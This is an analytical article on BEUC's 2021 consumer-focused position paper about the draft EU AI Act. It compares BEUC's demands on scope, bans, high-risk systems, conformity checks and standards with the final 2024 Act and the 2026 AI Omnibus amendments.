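# BEUC's 2021 position paper "Regulating AI to protect the consumer" and the EU AI Act

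## What is the paper, and what was it responding to?

BEUC's *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) is a position paper on the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is the Brussels umbrella group for national consumer organisations such as Test Achats in Belgium, UFC-Que Choisir in France and vzbv in Germany. It represents them before the EU institutions, and the EU pays part of its costs. (The initials come from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs.) In the paper, BEUC asked for binding principles for every AI system, wider bans, rights for individual consumers, collective redress and independent checks on risky systems. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, so these demands can now be compared with the law.

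The cover has the reference BEUC-X-2021-088 and the date 7 October 2021, although BEUC's website lists the paper under 6 October. BEUC works through the draft AI Act in twelve chapters and 36 numbered pages, and most subsections end with the changes it wants. It wrote the ninth chapter, on technical standards, with ANEC, the association that represents consumers in European standard-setting.

The paper is friendlier in tone than its list of demands might suggest. BEUC welcomed the decision to legislate, and it had sat on the expert group whose ethics guidelines the European Commission used for the draft's main requirements. But BEUC thought the draft "generally fails to address consumers' core concerns and expectations", mostly because the draft covered so few AI systems. Its press release on the day the draft came out, *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection*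 (2021), already made two of the main complaints, that the rules covered too few uses of AI and that they left consumers exposed to economic harm.

### The Commission's draft

That draft was the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, dated 21 April 2021. The Commission, the EU's executive, modelled it on product safety law. Makers of medical devices, for example, must show before sale that their devices meet legal requirements, and national authorities police the market afterwards. The Commission wanted something similar for certain AI systems. It relied on the EU's power to make rules for the single market. One of its aims was to stop member states from each writing their own AI law.

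Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Lighter duties fall on the business or public body that uses the system, called the "user" in the 2021 proposal and the "deployer" in the final Act. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring program to a bank, the firm is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the person applying for the loan is neither.

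The duties are heavier or lighter depending on what the system is for. Article 5 of the 2021 proposal banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people who are vulnerable through age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.

Nearly all the Act's requirements applied to high-risk AI systems, the tier below the banned uses. A system was high-risk if it was part of a product, such as a toy or a machine, for which EU law already required an independent safety check. It was also high-risk if its use appeared in Annex III, which listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, that the Commission thought dangerous mainly to fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks throughout its life, train it on data of adequate quality, document it, build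 in logging and make human oversight possible. The system also had to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and security.

The provider would have to prove all this before sale, in a conformity assessment. For AI inside regulated products, the independent body that already checked the product would check the AI too. Providers would check almost all Annex III systems themselves, with an exception for remote biometric identification, and then enter them in a public EU database. The Commission defended self-checking by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

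Outside the high-risk class, very little was compulsory. People had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot, an emotion recognition system, a system that sorts people by biometric traits, or a deepfake. For all other AI, the Commission proposed only voluntary codes of conduct.

Consumer organisations sent only nine of the 1,215 contributions to the public consultation that the Commission held in 2020 while preparing the AI Act. Companies and business associations sent 352, although other non-governmental organisations sent another 129.

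### The consumer protection gap

BEUC's criticism starts with the law's aims. The Commission's 2021 proposal had four specific objectives, covering safety and fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, enforcement, and the single market. These objectives don't mention consumers, although the recitals, the non-binding explanatory paragraphs before the articles, do. BEUC wanted Article 1 to name consumer protection as an objective, alongside health, safety, the environment and fundamental rights.

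BEUC also objected to the definitions in the 2021 proposal. Article 3(4) excluded anybody using an AI system in a "personal non-professional activity" from the definition of "user". So a person talking to a voice assistant at home was not a user, and neither was our loan applicant, who does not operate the system at all. BEUC asked for a definition of "consumer" to cover such people.

Excluding consumers from the definition of "user" is, by itself, less of a slight than BEUC suggests. Users had obligations under the 2021 proposal, and the Commission estimated that human oversight alone could cost each of them €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which would be an unreasonable burden on a household. The bigger problem is that the draft had no other term for the people affected by AI systems, which made it unlikely to give them rights.

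BEUC's best textual evidence is a definition that the Commission borrowed. Article 65(1) of the 2021 proposal sets out when an AI system counts as "presenting a risk", a phrase taken from the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation. In that regulation, the phrase covers dangers to health and safety, consumer protection, the environment, public security and other public interests. The Commission kept health and safety, added fundamental rights and dropped the rest, including consumer protection.

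Then there is harm, a word the 2021 proposal uses often and never defines. The two bans on manipulation counted only physical or psychological harm, so a trick that merely cost people money fell outside them. BEUC also listed kinds of harm that a law built around single victims and single events tends to miss:

- harm to society as a whole;
- harm that builds up over time, as when a recommender system works on a child for years;
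- harm at one remove, where one company sorts people into categories and another (a dating service, in BEUC's example) uses the categories to hurt them.

BEUC proposed a modest remedy based on the EU's existing general method for assessing product risks, which counts economic harm to consumers. It wanted the recitals to refer to the definition in that method and add collective harm.

*The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act COM (2021) 206*, a separate study from a consumer policy perspective, identified the same gap as BEUC. It found that "at first sight" the draft seemed to ignore consumer interests, and cited the narrow bans on manipulation as one reason.

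In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission described the new law as a complement to existing consumer and data protection law, and suggested that those older laws could deal with other manipulation of adults. On this view, consumers are missing from the AI Act because other laws already protect them. Whether there is a gap then depends on how well those laws work for AI. BEUC thought they worked badly, because the rights to learn about automated decisions and to contest them applied only in certain situations, and EU law did not guarantee that AI systems were safe. Yet BEUC also considered existing consumer law a better model in one respect, because it does not require proof that a trader intended to manipulate. If that law already covers manipulation without proof of intent, the claim of a gap looks a little weaker and the Commission's decision to rely on older laws more defensible, at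 least for that problem.

The lawmakers mostly sided with the Commission. Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) now states aims, including a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. It names democracy, the rule of law and the environment as part of fundamental rights. BEUC had asked for the environment and consumers in the same sentence, but of the two, Article 1 mentions only the environment. The Act replaced "user" with "deployer" but kept the exclusion for personal use. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not "consumer".

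Consumers made some gains in the final Act. Article 2 extends the law to "affected persons" in the EU, so the Act now has a term that covers the loan applicant, though Article 3 does not define it. Recital 5 acknowledges that AI can cause economic and societal harm as well as physical and psychological harm. Article 2(9) leaves EU consumer law unchanged, and recital 9 specifies that consumers keep all their existing rights and remedies, including compensation. But BEUC had called those existing protections insufficient. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or pass rules on AI at work that are more favourable to workers, but Article 2 has no equivalent clause for consumers.

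The July 2026 amendment did not change the Act's aims, the term "deployer" or the consumer law clause, as shown in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the amended articles.

### The 2020 survey

BEUC cited a survey to show that consumers shared its worries. Nine of its member organisations had run the survey in November and December 2019. BEUC's full report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the method. A market research company asked 22 questions online of just over 1,000 people in each of Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and 1,500 in each of Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden. People in the first four countries could also answer by post. The samples were weighted to match each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Agence Europe's *European consumers not very reassured about artificial intelligence* puts the total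 at 11,500 people.

Respondents liked the idea of AI. 91% thought it somewhat or very useful for predicting traffic accidents, 87% for predicting health problems and 81% for predicting financial problems. But they trusted the companies behind it much less. In Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, 64% agreed or strongly agreed that companies use AI to manipulate consumer decisions, compared with 52% in the other five countries.

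The gap between 64% and 52% probably means less than it seems to, because only people in the second group of countries could choose "no opinion", which would lower that group's figure whatever people there believed. A highlighted box in the 2021 paper also mistakenly gives the same two percentages for people who agree that companies use AI to manipulate decisions "and abuse personal data". The survey covered the two issues separately, and fewer people expected AI to lead to more abuse of personal data (60% and 45%), so the claim about data lacked majority support in the larger group of countries.

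The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also objected that BEUC had asked people whether automated services treated them badly without asking the same about services run by humans, so the ratings had no benchmark. It added that BEUC had asked for opinions on technologies that many respondents had not used. BEUC's own figures support this second objection, since only 18% of respondents reported encountering product recommendations, the most commonly encountered automated service. These are good reasons to disregard the ratings of "bad service". They matter less for the answers on manipulation, which measure suspicion, because people can be suspicious of things they have never knowingly used. The survey cannot show that the suspicion was correct, or what consumers thought of the 2021 proposal, which appeared more than a year after the survey ended.

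### The path to law and the other voices

Two institutions had to agree on the Commission's draft. The Council of the EU, where national governments sit, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. They reached a political deal on 9 December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to the timeline in European Sources Online's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, followed on 8 July 2026. It amended the Act and delayed parts of it because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

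By the time BEUC published its paper, others had already asked for much of what is in it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued a joint opinion on the draft on 18 June 2021 with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. BEUC relied on that opinion repeatedly when it argued for wider bans. ANEC (2021) published comments in July. vzbv's *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021) followed on 5 August. It included a chapter of proposals for sharpening the Act's consumer focus, and BEUC cited it on emotion recognition in shops.

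These organisations were not all independent of one another. vzbv is a BEUC member, and ANEC wrote a chapter of the paper and shares BEUC's street address in Brussels. BEUC also kept lobbying after 2021. In July 2023 it urged the negotiators to prefer Parliament's text to the Council's on most points, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*. Any influence of the paper itself is therefore hard to isolate. Where the final Act matches something that both BEUC and the data protection bodies had asked for, the joint opinion is at least as plausible a cause, since it came first and the Commission had formally consulted those bodies.

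## Should the law cover every AI system or only high-risk ones?

BEUC wanted the AI Act to apply to every AI system, with stricter obligations for those that pose greater risks. It objected that the 2021 proposal focused on high-risk systems and left out most of the AI that consumers encounter, such as smart meters, connected toys, virtual assistants and the software that selects what people see on social media. An energy supplier could, for example, use smart meter data to charge a household more during the hours when it usually uses the most electricity.

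BEUC's simplest argument is that a consumer harmed by an AI system doesn't care which risk tier the system was in. That is true, and it is a good reason to give every victim a remedy, but it doesn't by itself justify imposing duties on every system before sale. Lawmakers have to decide in advance which systems are worth the cost of checking, and the likelihood of harm is surely relevant to that decision.

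BEUC also expected the high-risk list to become outdated. Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could add a use to Annex III only if it fell within an area already listed there and posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It could not add uses in new sectors or uses that caused only economic harm. BEUC was especially worried about general-purpose AI, which buyers can adapt to uses that nobody has assessed. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT a little over a year after the paper supported this concern, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill that had none. Even so, the final Act kept both limits on additions to Annex III.

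The best argument in the paper is that member states couldn't fill the gaps left by a narrow EU law. Recital 1 of the 2021 proposal would stop them from restricting AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Lawyers call this maximum harmonisation, which means that no country may be stricter than the EU rule. Since the proposal defined AI very broadly and regulated little of it, the EU would impose almost no duties on virtual assistants, for example, and France couldn't add any. BEUC asked for a recital that let member states add limits to protect the public interest and individuals.

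Lawmakers refused, and recital 1 of the final Act has the same wording. The practical effect is less clear. Recitals are not legally binding, and the final Act does not affect EU consumer law, so a country could probably still act against a misleading virtual assistant under its consumer rules. A national law aimed specifically at virtual assistants would be much harder to defend.

BusinessEurope, the confederation of national business federations, thought the draft was already too broad. In its position paper *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), published three weeks after BEUC's, it wanted duties only where someone had shown a clear gap in existing law, and it warned that the administrative burden could discourage investment. It also wanted a narrower definition of AI, taken from the Commission's expert group. BEUC cited the same group but asked the Commission to keep the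 draft's broad definition unchanged.

Even BEUC did not want the law to cover everything the 2021 proposal defined as AI. The proposal's definition included "statistical approaches", which, read literally, covers an Excel file with a regression formula. BEUC asked for a recital explaining that such spreadsheets would typically fall outside the law. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about the harmed consumer, because a lender who turns people down over a bad formula in a spreadsheet does them the same harm as one who uses machine learning. BEUC gave an example of what to exclude but no test, so under its plan companies would have argued about whether their product was AI at all instead of whether it was high-risk. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, and its recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

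### Binding principles and three tiers

BEUC proposed binding principles for all AI: transparency, accountability, fairness, non-discrimination, safety and robustness. Accountability, for example, would require every provider to monitor its system regularly, with humans involved, and to be able to show that it complies with the law. The non-discrimination principle would go further than existing equality law, which mostly covers discrimination based on traits such as race. AI can sort people into groups that match no such trait, and BEUC wanted the principle to cover unfair discrimination on economic grounds too.

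In addition to the principles, BEUC wanted low, medium and high tiers of risk. Every provider would have to assess its own system before use and at regular intervals afterwards, to assign it a tier and rule out any banned practice. The assessment would cover economic harm, harm to society and harm to the environment, as well as health and fundamental rights. Medium-risk systems would need an audit trail and be subject to reporting duties.

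BEUC's proposal has a weakness that it did not address. BEUC distrusted self-assessment of high-risk systems because of the conflict of interest, yet it let providers decide whether an unlisted system was high-risk, where the temptation to understate the risk is strongest. A provider that chose a lower tier would have to show its reasoning to the authorities only if they asked.

Fairness is the hardest of the principles to defend. BEUC wanted AI to be fair to individuals and to society in its data, methods, intent and results, but it gave no test for any of these. EU law already uses open standards of this kind in data protection and in the rules on unfair commercial practices, so vagueness alone doesn't make the principle unworkable. But a company can at least ask whether a sales practice misleads a customer. It is hard to see how the maker of a photo app would show that the app is fair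 to society, as the accountability principle would require.

Another objection to covering every system is that product safety, data protection and consumer law already apply to low-risk AI. BEUC answered that people can contest an automated decision under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, only if the decision involves personal data, and that the product liability rules, then 36 years old, were out of date. The objection is now fairly strong for social media feeds, because the EU has since adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their systems and submit to audits. It is weaker for smart-meter pricing, where a consumer would have to show that the price breaks some general rule on unfair practices.

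Parliament took up the idea of general principles in June 2023. A law firm's note, bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence*, lists six:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- social and environmental well-being.

Operators only had to "make every effort" to follow the principles, according to the summary in the legislative record of the European Parliament and Council, so even this version was softer than what BEUC wanted. The negotiators then dropped the article. In the final Act, recital 27 only recommends the expert group's ethical principles as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, which is roughly what the Commission had offered in 2021.

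Apart from the bans, Article 4 was the closest the final Act came to a general duty. It required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving this task to governments instead. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) opposed the change, and lawmakers settled on a weaker duty, under which companies must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

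### The high-risk list and the insurance evidence

BEUC also asked for Annex III to include AI used for payments, debt collection and, above all, insurance. Its main evidence came from its Dutch member, Consumentenbond, which had reported that home insurance premiums rose by up to 30% for some groups as insurers began relying on data from big data firms, some of it false. BEUC added that British comparison sites had quoted higher car insurance prices to people whose names suggested an ethnic minority, and that Americans in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than those elsewhere with similar accident rates. It feared that increasingly fine-grained pricing would leave some people uninsurable.

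These cases are not strong evidence about AI in particular. The 30% figure is the largest rise, not a typical one, and false data would produce a wrong price in any software. The cases are better evidence that personalised pricing can hurt people who cannot find out why they pay more. That would justify duties on data quality, which high-risk status brings.

Lawmakers added insurance to Annex III, but only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Home and car insurance stayed off the list, so a repeat of any of BEUC's three cases would still fall outside the high-risk rules, as would debt collection.

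Lawmakers lengthened the list of high-risk systems but also let companies exempt some systems on it. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the provider of an Annex III system can conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people cannot receive this exemption. A provider that uses it must document its reasons and register the system in the EU database.

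BEUC opposed this exemption. In July 2023 it asked the negotiators to return to the Commission's original classification, as Agence Europe reported, and that October it signed an open letter on the subject with more than 100 other organisations. BEUC still calls it a "self-exemption regime". The criticism is fair even though BEUC itself proposed self-classification in 2021, because its scheme was meant to catch risky systems missing from the list, whereas Article 6(3) lets providers exempt listed systems.

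### Who checks, and against what?

BEUC wanted an independent body to check every high-risk system before sale. It argued that self-assessment can't cope with the complexity of AI risks, and that it leaves the judgment of whether a product complies to a company that wants to sell it as fast as possible. It cited a survey that found independently checked products considerably safer than those whose makers simply declared them compliant. The survey deserves some suspicion because it came from the International Federation of Inspection Agencies, whose members are paid to do independent checks.

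The Commission chose self-assessment because AI auditors were scarce, and they still seem to be. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo writes that few bodies are yet able to run assessments under all the relevant EU laws. If lawmakers had required outside assessment, as BEUC asked, makers of credit-scoring and recruitment systems would be competing for the same few assessors, but the demand created by the law might also have produced more of them.

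Lawmakers kept self-assessment for nearly all the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Only biometric systems may need an outside check, and their providers can avoid it by following harmonised standards in full.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. BEUC and ANEC accepted standards for technical matters only. They cited Article 10(2)(f) of the 2021 proposal, which required providers to examine their data for possible biases but did not specify which biases are unlawful. If a standards committee settles that, a private body has decided a question of fundamental rights, and an authority that disagrees has to overcome the presumption. Industry dominates these committees. Consumer groups lack the money and experts to take part properly, and they have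 even less say in the international standards that European bodies increasingly adopt.

BEUC and ANEC quoted an Advocate General of the EU's Court of Justice, who had described standardisation as "legislative delegation" to a private body. In the passage in their footnote, however, the Advocate General stresses that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and that the law's essential requirements strictly govern it, which counts against calling it delegation. But requirements can only govern a standard if they are specific, and the 2021 proposal's requirements on bias were not specific.

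BEUC got part of what it wanted here. Article 10(2)(f) of the final Act says providers must look for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Standards bodies can still decide how providers should look for them.

### General-purpose models and BEUC's verdict

The chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, was the largest addition to the Commission's draft. Developers must document a model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it and reduce the risks. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The chapter's rules apply whether or not a model is put to a high-risk use. According to Agence Europe,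 BEUC had asked for such rules on generative AI in July 2023.

On the day of the political deal, BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023) called the result "underwhelming". BEUC complained that toys and virtual assistants would be "basically unregulated" and that general-purpose models would not need an independent audit. It was pleased that insurance had become high-risk, but did not mention that most kinds of insurance had been left out. It also called on authorities to use product safety, data protection and consumer law as "an additional safety net", which is close to the Commission's position in 2021.

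### The AI Omnibus

The high-risk duties still do not apply. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers argued that, because standards and national authorities were both late, keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs too much.

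BEUC replied that the companies asking to "stop the clock" were mainly the ones that had held up the standards, but its evidence was an open letter from opponents of the delay. Caroli makes a better objection in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, which is that the Act could legally have applied without the standards, because they are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. In practice, though, the Act needed national enforcement, and governments were to blame for the lack of it. BEUC's 2021 warning that the law relied too heavily on standards turned out to be right, though for a reason BEUC had not given.

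Some effects of the delay will be permanent. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The provider may also keep selling new copies of the same model. So a bank could buy a credit-scoring program in November 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk duties applying, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, in August 2030.

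Lawmakers also moved machinery out of the Act's high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery rules. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) warned of "significant gaps" because those rules weren't designed with AI in mind. This seems overstated, since the Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery rules that reflect those in the Act and provide a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by the same date in August 2028. There will be a gap if the Commission is late, which is possible given the record so far.

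The new definition of "safety component" may matter more to consumers. AI inside a regulated product is usually high-risk only if it is one. The definition now excludes AI that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), BEUC welcomed the fact that toys and medical devices stay within the Act. But the voice in a talking toy probably counts as convenience, so BEUC's 2023 complaint about toys mostly still applies.

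BEUC also objected to two other parts of the deal. The first lets the Commission limit particular duties for products covered by a safety law that is at least as strict. Overall protection must not fall, and Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's decision, but BEUC expects further deregulation. The second extends some of the lighter rules for small firms to mid-sized ones, although BEUC had argued that duties should depend on a system's risk, not its maker's size.

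Some of the changes that BEUC opposed failed, though many others had objected too. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it had declared the standards and other tools ready, or on set dates in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. BEUC asked that any extension be unconditional, and lawmakers fixed the dates. The Commission also wanted to end registration for systems exempt under Article 6(3). BEUC argued that nobody could then see how often companies exempt themselves, or in which sectors and countries. Lawmakers kept the registration, but the form no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons or a list of the countries where the system is on sale. *The AI Omnibus*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which works on automated decisions, also criticised the loss of public transparency.

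Critics on the other side think the Act still regulates too much. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur with a program that adapts lessons to each child. He would not enter the European market because he believed the program would soon be illegal there. He was wrong, since a high-risk system is legal if it meets the requirements, but his misunderstanding still kept a useful product out of Europe. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

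In the Verfassungsblog article, Raposo considers the high-risk duties excessive and argues that delaying them doesn't solve the problem. She welcomes a new ban on AI-made sexual images but considers the other changes mostly cosmetic. She argues that a company that lacks a standard today may still lack it in December 2027, and that the uncertainty until then favours companies with the most lawyers. BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, wants a stricter law but made a similar complaint in May 2026, saying that the rushed deal had left the rules more complex and less effective.

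## Which uses of AI did BEUC want banned, and which were?

The 2021 proposal banned four practices. BEUC welcomed this because it considered some uses of AI too dangerous to allow. It also wanted all four bans widened and two more added, on emotion recognition and on AI without a scientific basis. The final Act has eight bans, and the AI Omnibus added two more. All ten already apply, unlike the high-risk duties.

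### Manipulation

The first ban in the 2021 proposal was on AI that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. BEUC wanted the ban to cover economic harm too. Its main example was the "loyalty penalty", where insurers raise prices for the customers who seem least likely to switch. British and Irish financial regulators had found insurers doing this. But it is a poor example of manipulation, because the insurer only profits from what customers would have done anyway. A footnote cites a better example, a New York Times story about web pages that manipulated people into donating more to Donald Trump than they knew or had planned.

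BEUC also objected to the words "in order to", which it read as requiring proof that a company meant to distort behaviour. EU consumer law has no such requirement, and BEUC thought intent would be so hard to prove that the ban would be unenforceable in practice. An AI system may also distort behaviour without the company intending it. For example, a program that a shop trains only to increase sales could learn to pressure anxious customers.

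BEUC also wanted the word "subliminal" removed, because it limited the ban to techniques that people barely notice, and some manipulation is quite open. BEUC cited research by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz on websites designed to frustrate or anger people, which often succeed in manipulating people even though people resent them.

Lawmakers accepted much of this. Article 5(1)(a) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the ban on subliminal ones. The ban applies if distorting people's behaviour is "the objective, or the effect" of the system, so the shop could no longer defend itself by saying nobody had planned the pressure. It might still argue that "purposefully" requires some intent, at least for techniques that are manipulative but not deceptive.

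The article no longer limits the kind of harm, and since recital 5 recognises economic harm, a financial loss can count. However, the harm now has to be "significant", a word the Act doesn't define. Losing €5 to a trick is hardly significant harm to one customer, but the ban also covers harm to a "group of persons", so taking €5 from each of a million customers might qualify.

The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques may still not cover open pressure. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Someone who gives up on cancelling a subscription after the sixth "are you sure?" screen has been worn down, but she knows what is happening, so it is hard to argue that the screens left her uninformed.

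BEUC also wanted the ban to cover manipulation that damages democracy or the rule of law, but the Act's ban covers only manipulation that harms persons or groups.

### Vulnerable consumers and digital asymmetry

The second ban in the 2021 proposal protected only people vulnerable because of age or disability. BEUC pointed out that a company could therefore use AI to exploit someone's gambling addiction for money. It also wanted the ban to cover temporary vulnerability, such as grief or emotional distress.

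Its more ambitious demand was based on the idea of digital asymmetry, which comes from *Structural asymmetries in digital consumer markets* (2021), a study by Natali Helberger and three other legal scholars that BEUC published. Consumer law traditionally assumes an average consumer who can look after herself, and makes special allowance for groups who can't. According to the study, this division doesn't work online, where every consumer is vulnerable. Consumers are vulnerable partly for "structural" reasons, because digital markets prevent them from dealing with companies on an equal footing, and partly for "architectural" ones, because of how companies design and run their interfaces. A visitor to a shop's website sees only her own screen, but the site can record what she hesitates over, compare her with thousands of others and change what she sees next.

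This is a convincing description of online shopping, but it fits badly into a ban on exploiting the vulnerable. If everyone is vulnerable, the ban's reach depends entirely on what counts as exploitation. Ordinary personalised advertising might well count, since BEUC mentioned consumers "made vulnerable" by personalisation. The study itself proposed a narrower remedy, requiring companies that offer data-driven services to consumers to prove that they comply with the law.

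Lawmakers didn't adopt the concept of digital asymmetry. Article 5(1)(b) of the final Act protects people who are vulnerable because of "their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Like the ban on manipulation, it doesn't require intent, but the harm must be significant. Unlike that ban, it covers only harm to individuals, so small losses spread over many people probably don't count. A gambler deep in debt could rely on his economic situation, but a rich gambler would have to argue that addiction is a disability. Grief probably isn't covered, although a widow might be able to argue that widowhood is a social situation.

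### Social scoring by a rental platform

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned social scoring only by public authorities or those acting for them. BEUC wanted the ban extended to companies and gave the example of Airbnb, which had patented an AI system that could score people's trustworthiness from social media and other online data. BEUC did not claim that Airbnb was using the system. It also argued, citing Wikipedia's article on the panopticon, that scoring changes people's behaviour because they know they are being watched.

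Suppose a rental platform uses AI to read several years of a guest's social media posts, gives her a low trust score and refuses her booking. The 2021 proposal would have allowed this because the platform is a private company. Annex III didn't list such scoring either, so the platform would have had none of the duties for high-risk AI. BEUC's version would have banned the platform from using AI to judge her trustworthiness from her behaviour or personal attributes, even if it then accepted her booking.

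Article 5(1)(c) of the final Act no longer mentions public authorities, so it applies to the platform. A score based on someone's behaviour or personality over a period of time is illegal if it leads to bad treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour. Our guest wrote her posts for friends, not landlords, so the refusal looks illegal on the first ground and quite possibly on the second.

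The score is legal, however, if the platform uses only its own records and refuses a guest who wrecked two flats, because the data comes from the same context and the refusal seems proportionate. BEUC wanted both conditions dropped, so its ban would have covered this case too. It would arguably have covered credit scoring as well, since whether people repay their debts is evidence of their trustworthiness. The lawmakers' version seems better in these cases, because it stops the platform from searching through people's private lives but lets it protect its hosts.

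BEUC had a point about data collected for scoring. If a rental platform makes guests fill in a personality questionnaire before they book, the data comes from the rental context, so the guests are protected only by the requirement that their treatment be justified and proportionate.

### Face recognition

The 2021 proposal banned the police, with exceptions, from using live remote biometric identification in public places, for example by scanning the faces of passers-by and comparing them with a database. It did not ban private companies from doing the same. BEUC wanted private use in public places banned "without exceptions" and asked the EU to consider a full ban for public bodies too.

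BEUC's evidence was a study for the Arbeiterkammer, an Austrian associate member of BEUC. The study described face recognition as the biometric technology most dangerous to fundamental rights and democracy, because of high error rates, discrimination, mass surveillance and loss of anonymity. But according to BEUC's summary, the study concluded that face recognition needed strict regulation, which is less than a ban without exceptions.

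Lawmakers refused to extend the ban on live biometric identification beyond law enforcement. Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act also lets police use it to search for missing people and certain crime victims, to prevent serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in serious crimes. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces does not breach this ban, but it must comply with the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data.

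Article 5(5) lets member states pass "more restrictive laws on the use of remote biometric identification systems", a rare exception to the rule that no country may be stricter than the Act. The sentence is in a paragraph about the police but isn't limited to them, so a country could probably ban face recognition in shops.

The final Act also adds a ban that directly affects private companies, which may not build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

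### Emotion recognition and unproven AI

In the 2021 proposal, the only specific duty for emotion recognition was to tell people about it. BEUC wanted a ban except for strictly limited purposes such as health and research. It worried about cameras that read a shopper's feelings and change what she is offered. It also doubted that the technology worked, citing *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who wrote that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile".

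These two reasons are in tension, since a camera that can't tell what a shopper feels will be bad at exploiting those feelings. An inaccurate camera can still do harm, for instance if it leads a shop's security staff to treat a nervous customer as a thief. But the review is about faces, and it doesn't rule out that software can detect emotions from a voice or a heartbeat. Manipulation is the better reason for a ban, because the risk grows as the technology improves.

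Article 5(1)(f) of the final Act bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop can therefore still legally use a camera to infer its customers' emotions. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that other uses of emotion recognition are permitted but classed as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

BEUC had more success with the definition of biometric data. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined emotion recognition as using biometric data, and biometric data as data that can identify a person. BEUC warned that a company could escape the rules by using slightly less data than it would need to identify anyone. The final Act's definition no longer mentions unique identification, which closes most of this loophole. The data must still be personal data, so a company might still avoid the rules by claiming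 that its system is completely anonymous.

BEUC's last proposed ban was on AI whose scientific validity is unproven or whose claimed benefits scientists have debunked. It had in mind fraud and programs that supposedly read someone's character or sexual orientation from their face. Lawmakers were probably wise not to adopt a general ban, because almost any new product is unproven at first and BEUC didn't explain who would decide when the proof was good enough. A ban limited to debunked claims would have been easier to defend.

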